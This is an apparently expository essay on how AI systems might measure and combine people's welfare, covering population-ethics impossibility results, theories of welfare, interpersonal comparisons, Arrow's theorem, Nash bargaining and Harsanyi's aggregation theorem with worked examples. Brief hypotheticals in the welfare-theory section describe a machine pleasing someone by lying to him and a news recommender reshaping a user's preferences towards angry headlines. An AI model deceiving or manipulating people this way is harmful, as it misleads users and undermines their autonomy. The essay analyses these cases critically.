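Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. A utility function ranks every pair of populations, so it must break at least one premise, and he considers it irresponsible to choose which one while people disagree about the choice. Learning the function from human judgements doesn't help, because the result still ranks every pair. He proposes that the system instead use either a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked, or a probability for each comparison, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B.

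A partial ranking doesn't satisfy the premises either. The proof above doesn't assume that every pair of populations can be compared, and Arrhenius designed his 1999 theorem to allow for pairs that can't. Eckersley proves that a partial ranking which contradicts none of the premises must leave at least two of the comparisons open. Suppose it left open only whether C is at least as good as B. By the other three premises, B is at least as good as A, A is at least as good as D, and D is better than C. B is therefore better than C, which contradicts inequality aversion. So a partial ranking that contradicts none of the four premises satisfies at most two of them, while a utility function can satisfy three if it contradicts the fourth.

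The designer also has to decide which outcomes to leave unranked, and some of these may not look hard to compare. Parfit suggested that some populations are only "imprecisely" comparable, because a gain in equality or total welfare can come with a loss of the best things in life. He applied this to a step in which the best-off people fall from welfare level 101 to 99. Arrhenius replied that the worse-off people rise from 95 to 99 in the same step, so the best things in their lives may improve by more than the others lose. It is hard to see why a machine should be unable to rank the outcomes before and after this step.

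The probabilistic version also has a problem, because any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four premises. The probabilities of breaking each premise must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 25% or more. Eckersley proves the same result for a cycle of any length *n*, with a minimum of 1/*n*. Suppose a system thinks it equally likely that the right rule is to add up welfare, to average it, or to look only at the best-off person. Two of the three rules put B above A, two put C above B, all three put D above C, and two put A above D. A system that always follows the more probable ranking would trade A for B, B for C, C for D and D for A. It would have the same kind of circular preferences that cost Ana three cents. Eckersley suggests that a system could act only when one option leads in probability by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. Requiring a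 margin of more than one third would stop the circle in this example, but the system would have to ask about most of these choices, and the people it asks tend to accept all four premises.

More generally, Russell points out that if an agent can never learn more about which objective is right, it can average over the possibilities, which gives it a single definite objective again. Uncertainty makes a lasting difference only if more evidence can arrive. A machine can learn whether Ana likes quiet afternoons, but it is much less clear what evidence would show whether two trillion drab lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. Eckersley's system doesn't have to average over the possibilities, and he gives a good reason not to. Suppose a designer weights the average and total rules so that they matter equally for ten billion people. For a trillion people, raising everyone's welfare by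 one point would increase the total a hundred times as much but the average by the same one point, so the total would determine nearly everything.

A designer could instead accept one of the uncomfortable results. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and a utility function that adds up welfare is consistent. But *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* still derives a contradiction after replacing the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a weaker, more convincing premise, so accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't solve every version of the problem.

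Many decisions may not depend on which premise is false. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises the possibility that, given the facts about climate change, all the rival rules favour the same policy. Eckersley answers a similar point by noting that programs that allocate doctors' time and money already trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility. This is a reason to check whether the rules disagree in a particular case before worrying about the theorem.

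His inference is therefore too strong. The theorem shows that any ranking of populations has some drawback, but not that a utility function has worse drawbacks than the alternatives. His better argument is that nobody has the authority to settle a disputed moral question by writing an answer into software. That supports asking people when the rules conflict, and a system with a utility function can do that too, if its designer makes consultation valuable.

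### Preferences, experiences and objective goods

Even if we knew exactly whose welfare to count, we would still have to decide what welfare is. Theories of welfare fall into three broad families. According to preference theories, your life goes well if you get what you want; according to experience theories, if it feels good to live; and according to objective-list theories, if it contains certain goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, whether or not you want or enjoy them. There are further choices within each family. As Korinek and Balwit note, a machine instructed to "make us happy" might aim for moment-to-moment pleasure or for satisfaction with life as a whole.

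The theories usually agree. Setting a patient's broken leg gives them what they want, relieves their pain and restores their health. But a powerful machine will face cases where the theories disagree.

Some people want others to suffer. Suppose Ben hates his neighbour and wants her café to fail. If the machine adds up satisfied preferences, Ben's wish counts in favour of ruining her, and a thousand people like Ben might outweigh her loss. If it adds up pleasant experiences, only Ben's enjoyment counts, and the machine could produce that by telling him falsely that the café has closed. An objective list can leave out pleasure in other people's misfortune. Under a preference theory, the designer can remove malicious preferences before adding up the rest, but the machine would have to identify them. The owner of the café across the road also wants Ben's neighbour to fail, because he would get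 her customers, and a program given only each man's preferred outcome could not distinguish his motive from Ben's.

Other preferences are about rank. If Ana and Ben each want the biggest house in the street, they can't both be satisfied. A machine that serves preferences might knock down part of Ben's house if that is cheaper than extending Ana's. Under an experience theory, their welfare depends on how they feel about their houses, so the machine could try to make them stop comparing. Most objective lists count a house's shelter and comfort but not its rank in the street. That seems right for houses but less so for respect, which depends partly on how others treat us compared with everyone else.

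Mistakes also make it hard to infer people's welfare from their choices and preferences. In Russell's example, a machine watches someone lose at chess. If it assumes that people always choose what they prefer, it will conclude that the player wanted to lose. It can avoid this error by modelling how people think, including how few moves ahead they can see. Ana's mistake is different. The machine has correctly identified her wish for a quiet afternoon, but she has that wish only because she doesn't know that the dust aggravates her asthma. A preference theorist can say that her welfare depends on what she would want if she knew. The machine then has to predict what Ana would choose if she were better informed, and she can't easily check its prediction. Many experience theorists would also favour vacuuming, if the asthma will make her feel worse later.

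The most serious difficulty is that a machine can change what people want. Russell asks whether it should serve a person's preferences as they were in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two. He warns that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose a news recommender shows Ana careful reporting, which she rates 6 out of 10, and then switches to angry headlines. After a year, she has come to want them and rates them 9. The recommender has improved her life according to her current preferences, but made it worse according to those she had at the start.

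Freezing the original preferences would prevent this manipulation, but it would also rule out most education. A child who hates practising the piano may be glad at twenty that somebody insisted, and Russell points out that newborn babies don't have the rich preferences of adults. Asking adults in advance which changes they would welcome helps, but a clever machine could influence their answers too. Experience theories offer no protection against manipulation, since the easiest way to make people feel good may be to alter their brains with a drug. Objective lists do best here, because changing what Ana wants doesn't change what is on the list. But somebody has to write the list, and Ana may reasonably object if a machine gives her knowledge and friendship instead of the television she asked for.

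AI designers still usually define welfare in terms of preferences, partly because people's choices are easy to record. They can avoid some of the dispute over welfare by having the machine act only where the theories agree. Korinek and Balwit propose something similar for disagreements in society. They suggest that the machine follow the rankings nearly everyone shares, such as that saving lives is good, and treat the rest as undecided. This approach would let a machine set broken legs, but it gives little guidance to a recommender, because nearly everything a recommender does affects what people want.

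### What it takes to measure welfare

Kuipers (2016) observes in *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* that everyone's welfare is "far more difficult to evaluate" than an agent's own reward. Even for one patient, small errors in the estimates can change the conclusion of the medical decision analysis he describes.

Suppose an operation has a 90% chance of curing a patient and a 10% chance of killing her, while medicine would leave her with symptoms. On a scale from 0 for death to 100 for full health, she rates life with the symptoms at 85. The operation has an expected utility of 90, so it looks better than the medicine. But if the risk of death is actually 16%, the operation's expected utility falls to 84 and the medicine is better. The medicine is also better if the risk is 10% but she rates life with the symptoms at 92, as she might on another day. Kuipers concludes that this kind of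 analysis is too slow for urgent decisions, but may be useful afterwards for judging whether a quick decision was justified.

Designers often avoid defining welfare by using a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what they care about. *Trust and Cooperation* describes an insurance company's model that used the cost of patients' treatment as a proxy for how ill they were. Minority patients had historically received less treatment for the same illness, so the model rated them as less ill than other patients with the same clinical evidence. If two people are equally ill, but one has had $10,000 of treatment and the other $6,000, such a model will give priority to the first. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because they would contain the same gap. A better proxy might, but the designer first has to notice that cost doesn't match illness, which requires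 some independent measure of illness.

### Can rough predictions still guide choice?

Even an agent that could measure present welfare perfectly would still have to predict how its actions affect welfare later. Kuipers calls it "completely infeasible" for an individual agent to calculate accurately how its actions will affect society in the long run. He shows why these effects matter with the example of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy man, sedated for a colonoscopy, and using his organs. Kuipers argues that if people learned that surgeons did this, many would avoid colonoscopies and die of undetected cancer, so sparing the man is better even if only the number of lives counts.

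That is plausible, but it depends on the numbers. Suppose 100,000 people a year have a colonoscopy, and one in 500 of these saves a life. Killing the patient saves four lives on balance, before counting anyone who then avoids the procedure. If 3% of people stay away for a year, six of them die, and the killing leads to a net loss of two lives. If only 1% stay away, two die, and the killing still saves two lives on balance. Few people would want the surgeon's decision to depend on a forecast of how many people will stay away.

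Still, an agent only has to rank its options, which doesn't require exact totals. Kuipers himself recommends approximate methods, and he counts expected utility among them when it is applied to a simplified model of the world. If one vaccine programme will save between 500 and 1,500 lives and another between 5 and 15, even a very rough estimate is enough to identify the better one. Effects too distant to foresee don't change the ranking if they are as likely to favour one programme as the other. But agents can predict the direction of some distant effects. Children saved by a vaccine may later have children, so the programme that saves more lives probably leads to a larger population, and whether that is an additional benefit depends on the disputed rules for comparing populations.

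Rough estimates are also less reliable when a machine searches through many options. Suppose it can choose a well-understood plan worth 55 or one of a hundred untested plans, each really worth 40. If its estimates for the untested plans have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking one will appear to be worth about 65, and the machine will almost always choose it over the better plan. The more plans it compares, the larger the winner's error is likely to be. It can correct for this by moving uncertain estimates towards what similar plans have achieved, if it has a reliable measure of how uncertain they are.

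## Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Even a designer who knows whose welfare to count, and can measure each person's exactly, can't add up the measurements without a shared scale. A shared scale requires judgements that one person gains or loses more than another, or is better or worse off. These judgements are called interpersonal comparisons, and people's own choices don't provide them.

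Suppose Ann and Bob have to live with the same option, and a machine chooses it by adding up their utilities.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Bob's numbers multiplied by 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 12 | 27 |

With the original numbers, the sum is highest for C. But the unit of Bob's utility is arbitrary, so 0, 32 and 20 represent his preferences as well as 0, 8 and 5 do. With either set, he likes B best and A least, and he prefers C to a coin toss between A and B. Yet the sum is highest for B when we use the larger numbers.

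Let k be the number of Ann's units that one of Bob's units is worth. The totals are 10 for A, 8k for B and 7 + 5k for C. A has the highest total if k is below 0.6, B if k is above about 2.33, and C in between. Bob's choices for himself can't reveal k, because he would make the same choices whatever its value. If Ann gives something up for Bob, that shows how much she cares about him, not how much he gains.

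### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

A common fix is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Ann's numbers for A, B and C become 1, 0 and 0.7, and Bob's become 0, 1 and 0.625. C then has the highest total, 1.325, compared with 1 each for A and B. Multiplying Bob's original numbers by 4 no longer changes the result.

If we add an option D that nobody can provide, worth 0 to Ann and 40 to Bob, Bob's scale has to stretch to 40. B then falls to 0.2 for him and C to 0.125. The totals are 1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.825 for C, so the choice moves to A, even though neither person has changed their mind about A, B or C. Bob gets his worst option because he values the unavailable D so highly, and he could get C back by claiming that D is worth only 8 to him. According to the online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every scaling that respects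 unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one person a dictator.

The designer could exclude D by scaling over only the available options. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, compare the two versions and give an example in which using only the available options goes badly wrong. Four children in a kindergarten get 1,001 toys each under plan x and 1,000 under plan y. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which y cures and x doesn't. If the scale includes only x and y, each of the four scores x at 1 and y at 0, and x wins by 4 to 1. Suppose the scale also includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies, although nobody is proposing them. If death scores 0 and 1,000 toys score 0.999, y wins by 4.995 to 4. Unavailable options can therefore provide the information we need. The difficulty with D is deciding whether it is a real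 possibility or something Bob only imagines.

Scaling each person's scores over the available options can also produce a cycle in the combined ranking. When there are only two options, everyone gives 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, so adding up the scores amounts to counting votes. Suppose one person ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. When the options are compared in pairs, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that other methods that rescale for each decision can produce cycles too.

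### Other scales, including money

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are just as even-handed as the 0-to-1 rule, such as giving everyone's worst option 0 and making each person's numbers add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods* argues for another way of choosing k, which is to give everyone's numbers the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

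| Rule | k without D | Choice | k with D | Choice among A, B and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 0, best 1 | 1.25 | C | 0.25 | A |
| Worst 0, total 1 | 1.31 | C | 0.32 | A |
| Equal variance | 1.27 | C | 0.28 | A |

The argument for equal variance is that it gives people an equal say. Suppose there are ten options, of which Ann likes one and Bob likes five others. The 0-to-1 rule counts Ann's gain from getting her option the same as Bob's gain from getting one of his. Equal variance counts Ann's gain about 1.7 times as much, because Bob likes more of the options. That may be a fair way to divide influence over a decision, but it doesn't show that Ann would enjoy her option more than Bob would enjoy one of his.

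AI researchers have to make the same choice. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study people who each delegate to their own AI agent. To compare two utility functions, they subtract a constant from each and divide the result by a measure of its size. They note that there are many possible ways to choose both the constant and the measure.

Measuring welfare in dollars still requires an interpersonal comparison, because it counts a dollar equally for everyone. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a firm either charges students $20 and adults $35 or charges everybody $30. Economists measure buyers' gain by how much more they would have been willing to pay. Separate prices give students a gain of $10,000 and adults $61,250, while the single price gives them $2,500 and $80,000. The single price therefore produces the larger total in dollars, $82,500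 against $71,250. If we instead score each group's gain as a fraction of what it would gain at a price of zero, the single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices now produce the higher total.

### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from what it consumes than other people lose by going without. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of food between a person, whose utility from x units is √x, and a monster, whose utility is 10√x. The sum of their utilities is largest when the monster gets about 99 units.

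Scaling everyone's welfare from 0 to 1 removes the monster's advantage. If each scores 0 with no food and 1 with all of it, the machine divides the food equally. But scaling also removes the advantage of someone with a real need. If one patient has a headache and another has severe burns, it gives complete relief from the headache the same weight as complete relief from the burns.

Sen (1999), in his Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, describes a person who gets less enjoyment than others from any given income, perhaps because of a disability. Suppose that person's utility from x dollars is half of √x and another person's is √x. If they share $100, the sum of their utilities is largest when the disabled person gets $20 and the other gets $80, so the person who was already worse off also gets less money. Noticing this requires comparing their welfare, but measuring it better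 wouldn't change the result. The remedy is to combine people's welfare in some way other than adding it up.

### What information a ranking may use

Sen asked which changes to the welfare numbers preserve the information in them. A rule for ranking outcomes is then legitimate only if its ranking stays the same under all of those changes. The table shows how three changes to Ann's and Bob's numbers affect two rules, one that uses the sum and one that uses only the welfare of whoever is worse off.

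| Change | Ann's A, B, C | Bob's A, B, C | Sum picks | Worst-off rule picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10, 0, 7 | 0, 8, 5 | C | C |
| Multiply Bob's by 4 | 10, 0, 7 | 0, 32, 20 | B | C |
| Subtract 10 from Bob's | 10, 0, 7 | −10, −2, −5 | C | B |
| Square everyone's | 100, 0, 49 | 0, 64, 25 | A | C |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out what each kind of information permits:

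- Order only: we know how each person ranks the options and nothing else. Any change that keeps each person's order is harmless, including all three in the table, so neither rule is legitimate.
- Differences: we can say that Ann gains twice as much as Bob, but not which of them is better off. We may add a different constant to each person's numbers, but must multiply everyone's by the same factor. The sum is legitimate, because subtracting 10 from Bob's numbers lowers every total equally.
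- Levels: we can say who is better off, but not by how much. Any change is harmless if it preserves order and is the same for everyone, as squaring is here. The worst-off rule is legitimate and the sum isn't.
- A shared zero: we can say only whether each person is above or below some line, such as a poverty line. We can count the people below it, with one fixed person's preferences breaking ties.

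If we can compare both differences and levels of welfare, we can use either the sum or the worst-off rule. With a common unit and a meaningful zero, we can also use rules that give extra weight to the badly off, such as adding up the square roots of people's welfare.

The expected-utility theorem provides slightly more information than a ranking of outcomes, but each person's unit of utility is still arbitrary. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 4 leaves his preferences unchanged but can change which option has the highest total across people, so adding his utilities to other people's is not valid.

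*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) uses this framework to define an aligned agent as one that always maximises expected future social welfare. The formula for social welfare depends on how far people's utilities are comparable. Berdoz and Wattenhofer have people report utilities between a fixed minimum and maximum, but point out that this doesn't make the reports comparable. For example, Ann and Bob may both answer 80 out of 100 but mean different things by it.

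### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved how little we can do with order alone. Take at least two people and at least three options. Arrow wanted a rule that turns the individual rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions, given here in their later, standard form:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the group's ranking is complete and transitive.
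- Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences the group always follows.

No rule meets all five. Majority voting fails the ordering condition when it goes in circles, as it did with x, y and z.

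Suppose a group has two members, Ann and Bob, and ranks A at least as high as B when Ann prefers A to B and Bob prefers B to A. Now let Ann rank the options A, B, C and let Bob rank them B, C, A. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B. It ranks B above C because both members do. By transitivity, it must rank A above C, although Bob prefers C to A. By independence again, the group must rank A above C whenever Ann prefers A to C and Bob prefers C to A. Repeating the argument with other rankings shows that Ann gets her way on every pair of options, which makes her a dictator. If the group had ranked B above A at the start, the same argument would show that Bob is the dictator.

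The lack of comparisons causes the problem in the second use of independence. Ann may gain a great deal from A over C while Bob loses little, or she may gain hardly anything while his loss is terrible. A rule based only on who prefers what has to treat both cases alike. If the rule can use comparable welfare numbers, independence requires only that the ranking of two options depend on nothing but everyone's welfare under those two. The rule can then rank A above C when Ann gains more than Bob loses, and C above A otherwise. With independence in this form, both the sum and the worst-off rule meet all five conditions. Sen proved that the theorem still holds if the rule can use the sizes of the gaps within each person's utilities but can't compare them between people.

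Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information the most promising escape. Scaling everyone from 0 to 1 over all possible options instead gives up independence, which is why D could change the choice. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) concludes that social choice doesn't strictly require comparisons, but defends a broader version of the claim that it does. The 0-to-1 rule seems to support the broader version, since it treats the distance from a person's worst option to their best as equally important for everyone.

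### Can we know what others feel?

Arrow deliberately left out comparisons between people, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Most economists had come to agree by the 1940s, but the argument is older. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who supposed that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. Jevons argued that nobody could ever discover the difference if that mind were equally more sensitive in every direction. Multiplying Bob's numbers by 4 is a milder case of the same problem. Even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, compared adding different people's happiness to adding apples to pears, in a remark that opens *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009). He still thought that political reasoning couldn't do without adding people's happiness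 together.

Lionel Robbins was the economist who did most to turn his profession against comparing one person's welfare with another's. He thought such comparisons rested on value judgements that economics couldn't verify, though an article on Mises Wire points out that he never dismissed them as meaningless. In his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he wrote that "no common denominator of feelings is possible", but he also called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

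The economist John Harsanyi, who defended comparisons in 1955, replied that people make them all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. He argued that if two people have similar bodies and backgrounds and behave alike in every way we can observe, we have no reason to suppose that one feels a thousand times more than the other. This answers Jevons about as well as anyone can answer a doubt about other minds, but it works best for people who are alike and helps much less with a newborn baby or a hen. Sen adds an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who found it hard to see how we could understand other people's feelings at all without comparing them with our own.

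Sen also points out that a decision may need only a rough comparison. Few people doubt that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, and we can be sure of this without measuring everyone's feelings exactly. For Ann and Bob, C is the best choice as long as one of Bob's units is worth between 0.6 and 2.33 of Ann's, so a machine that could establish that k is in this range wouldn't need to know its exact value.

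The difficulty of the comparison depends on what we take welfare to be. Feelings are the hardest to compare, because each person experiences only their own. If welfare means satisfied preferences, we could treat getting everything one wants as the same level for everybody, but then a person who is content only with champagne has a claim to more money than one who is happy with beer. Sen objects that people in lasting poverty or under oppression often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things, so their satisfied desires hide how badly off they are. He would compare what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health. Much of that can be observed, but someone still has to decide how much each ability matters.

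### Averaging opinions about heart transplants

Some systems compare people's welfare through a technical convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 26 people from academic communities about how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Respondents compared pairs of outcomes for the whole transplant system, described by six measures, including life-years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for disadvantaged patients and the distance each heart travels. After about 40 questions per person, an algorithm had estimated the weight each respondent gave each measure.

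The answers show only the ratios between a respondent's six weights, so the researchers had to choose a rule for the weights' overall size. They scaled each respondent's weights so that their squares add up to 1, then averaged the weights across respondents. They write that maximising the resulting function is equivalent to maximising utilitarian social welfare over the respondents' utilities. They acknowledge that averaging "requires fixing a common normalization" and that they could have made each person's weights add up to 1 instead.

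The two conventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy. Suppose one respondent cares only about life-years and another cares equally about all six measures. A new policy would raise the life-years score by 0.1 and lower each of the other five by 0.1. The first respondent gains 0.1 under either convention. The second loses 0.067 if the weights add up to 1, so average welfare rises. If the weight vectors instead have equal length, the second loses 0.163 and average welfare falls. Equal length gives more influence to people who care about many things, which nothing in the respondents' answers supports.

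The convention probably doesn't undermine the study's main result. In simulations, the optimised policy did better than the current one on five of the six measures, raising life-years gained per donor from 4.53 to 10.10. It did worse only on distance, which respondents cared about least. The weights matter more when we compare the optimised policy with one that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life-years. That policy yields slightly more life-years but fewer transplants for disadvantaged patients.

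The respondents were also judging a health system, not reporting their own welfare, so giving them equal influence is more like holding a vote than measuring what each of them stands to gain. The comparison between patients is built into the measures. Life-years gained per donor counts a year of one patient's life the same as a year of anyone else's, whatever those years are like for each patient.

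## Combining everyone's welfare into one objective

Even if we can measure everyone's welfare on one scale, with the same unit and zero for each person, a machine still needs a social welfare function to combine the numbers. The best-known are the sum, the minimum and the product, and they can rank the options differently even in a simple choice.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum | Minimum | Product |
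| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 11 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Z | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 21 |

The sum is highest for X, the minimum for Y and the product for Z. Under the sum, X beats Z because Alice gains 4 and Bob loses 2. Under the minimum, Y would still win even if Alice's welfare in Z were a million. The product depends on proportional changes. Going from Y to Z raises Alice's welfare by 75% and lowers Bob's by 25%, which increases the product. Going from Z to X raises Alice's by 57% but lowers Bob's by two thirds, which reduces it.

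### The product as a bargain

The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. Two people can agree on an option, or fail to agree and each get some fallback. Nash looked for a rule that meets four conditions. No other agreement should be better for one person without being worse for the other. If the two are in identical positions, they should do equally well. Changing the zero or unit of either person's utility should make no difference. Finally, removing options they wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the agreement. Only one rule meets all four, which is to maximise the product of the two gains over the fallback:

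(Alice's utility − her fallback) × (Bob's utility − his fallback)

To see why, we can set both fallbacks to 0 and choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person 1. No available agreement can then have a total utility above 2, because a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally gave that agreement would have a larger product. If every pair of utilities with a total of up to 2 were available, the first two conditions would require (1, 1). By the last condition, (1, 1) is still the solution after we remove the pairs that aren't available.

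Multiplying all of Bob's numbers by 4 multiplies every product by 4, so Z still wins. The winner therefore doesn't depend on how many of Alice's units one of Bob's is worth, but it does depend on the fallback, which the table sets at zero for both. If Bob could get 2 without an agreement, he would reject X, and Y would beat Z by 4 × 2 = 8 to 7 × 1 = 7. If instead Alice could get 6 on her own, she would reject Y, and X would beat Z by 5 to 3. People with better fallbacks get better deals, which is realistic for a negotiation but favours those who need the agreement least. For a machine that allocates a country's hospital beds, somebody would also have to decide what counts as failing to agree.

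In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with a reward that includes the square root of the product of user welfare and model welfare. They prefer this to a sum because it falls to zero if either side gets nothing, and because it directs training towards whichever side is doing worse. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 count the same as 0.6 and 0.6, although the first pair has a higher sum.

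"Model welfare" here is a score made up of answer quality (40%), appropriate length (20%), and reasoning that follows a set format and includes a good payoff table (40%), so it has little to do with how well a life goes. Half of user welfare is answer quality, and the rest is suitable length and quick reasoning. The two scores therefore reward much the same thing. User satisfaction rose by 11.3% in a small study, which supports the training method but doesn't show that maximizing the product of the two scores is a fair way to settle a real conflict.

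### Harsanyi's theorem

Choices between lotteries give a reason to prefer the sum. Suppose the numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in comparable units. A coin toss will give either Alice or Bob 9 and the other 1, while option Y gives both 4 for certain. Both prefer the toss because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. But each result of the toss has a minimum of 1 and a product of 9, compared with 4 and 16 for Y. A machine that maximises the expected minimum or the expected product will therefore choose Y, even though both prefer the toss.

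The machine could avoid this by multiplying their expected utilities instead. The toss then scores 5 × 5 = 25, more than Y's 16. But it also scores more than either of its possible results, which each score 9. An expected-utility maximiser can't rank a lottery above everything it might lead to, so, as Peitler and Schlag point out, Nash's solution can't come from a social ranking that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

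In 1955 Harsanyi proved that only a weighted sum avoids both problems. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his aggregation theorem for a fixed population, with three premises:

- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
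- Pareto principle: if lottery A is at least as good as B for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking has a utility function of the form

W = a × Alice's utility + b × Bob's utility

where a and b are positive weights, and likewise for more people.

The proof starts from the Pareto principle, which implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if Alice's expected utility is the same in both and so is Bob's. W therefore depends only on those two numbers. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between the values the two lotteries give that person. By the second premise, W is also halfway between its values for the two lotteries. The same holds for a weighted coin, with a weighted average in place of the midpoint, so W must be a linear function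 of the two expected utilities.

Suppose W is 0 when both get 0, 20 when only Alice gets 10, and 10 when only Bob gets 10. A fair coin toss between the last two outcomes gives each person an expected 5 and has a W of 15. Any other option that gives each of them 5 must also have a W of 15, which is 2 × 5 + 1 × 5. The weights are positive because a gain for one person that leaves nobody else worse off is an improvement.

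### What the weights can be

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If one unit of Bob's utility counts as much as k units of Alice's, the weighted sum is highest for X when k is below 2, for Z when k is between 2 and 3, and for Y when k is above 3. Harsanyi's premises therefore allow all three choices in the first table.

Critch and Russell (2017) prove more generally, in *Servant of Many Masters*, that if a machine acts for two people with the same beliefs and can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. If we plot the expected utilities that each policy gives the two people, the points form a shape with no dents, because mixing two policies gives any point on the line between them. A straight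 line can therefore touch the shape at any point on its upper-right edge without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives the weights. Maximising the minimum or the product of the utilities can also lead to Pareto-optimal choices, but the weights that would justify those choices change from one decision to the next.

Peitler and Schlag determine the weights by adding a requirement that swapping preferences between people makes no difference and by weakening one of Arrow's conditions. Everyone's utility, scaled from 0 to 1, then gets equal weight, which brings back the problems with that scale.

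Other work relaxes the premises. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* proves that the result holds approximately if the group only nearly respects unanimous preferences, so small departures from the Pareto principle don't justify a completely different formula. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend the theorem to people like Jane, the electrician who can't compare two careers. Such a person has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only if every function in the set agrees. The ordinary Pareto principle lets a planner keep one weighted sum and discard the rest. Kurata and Nakamura add the principle that the planner shouldn't judge A to be at least as good as B if nobody does. The planner must then keep a weighted sum for every way of picking one utility function from each person's set.

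### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and Alice and Bob both need it. Each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving it to Alice produces a total of 1, and so does tossing a coin for it. A machine that adds up utilities therefore rates the two options equally, although the toss seems fairer because it gives Bob a chance.

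A designer could tell the machine to break ties with a coin toss, but Bob would still have no chance of getting the kidney if Alice would get even 1% more from it.

A better reply is that the objection relies on too coarse a description of the outcomes. Losing a fair draw differs from being passed over, and this difference seems to justify a preference, as John Broome requires. If being passed over is worse for Bob by 0.1, giving Alice the kidney outright has a total of 0.9, and the toss is better while all three premises still hold. Diamond's supporters need some distinction like this too. If the coin lands in Alice's favour, a machine that always ranks a toss above giving her the kidney will toss again, and will never hand it over, unless it takes into account that Bob has already had his chance.

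This reply works only if being passed over makes Bob's life go worse. If he never finds out and we still think the unfairness matters, then the two procedures are equally good for each person but not equally good overall, which contradicts the Pareto principle. Someone who holds this view has to give up Harsanyi's third premise, even if they can keep the second.

Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have another reason to reject the third premise. The toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is certain to leave one person much worse off than the other, so an egalitarian may prefer to give each person 4. But a machine acting on this view would turn down a gamble that both Alice and Bob wanted, for the sake of an equality neither had asked for.

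### Are the utilities welfare?

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. The utilities in the theorem represent how people rank lotteries, and Sen saw no reason to think they also measure how well people's lives go. John Weymark developed this objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

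The difference can change a decision. Suppose the numbers in the first table are welfare levels, and both people are cautious enough that their utilities are the square roots of their welfare. The sum of utilities is then 4.32 for X, 4 for Y and 4.38 for Z. A machine that adds up utilities chooses Z, although total welfare is highest for X. Adding these utilities gives extra weight to the badly off, which many utilitarians reject.

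Weymark adds that even the sum depends partly on notation. If all utilities are positive, squaring them preserves everyone's rankings, but the formula for the group is then no longer a sum of utilities.

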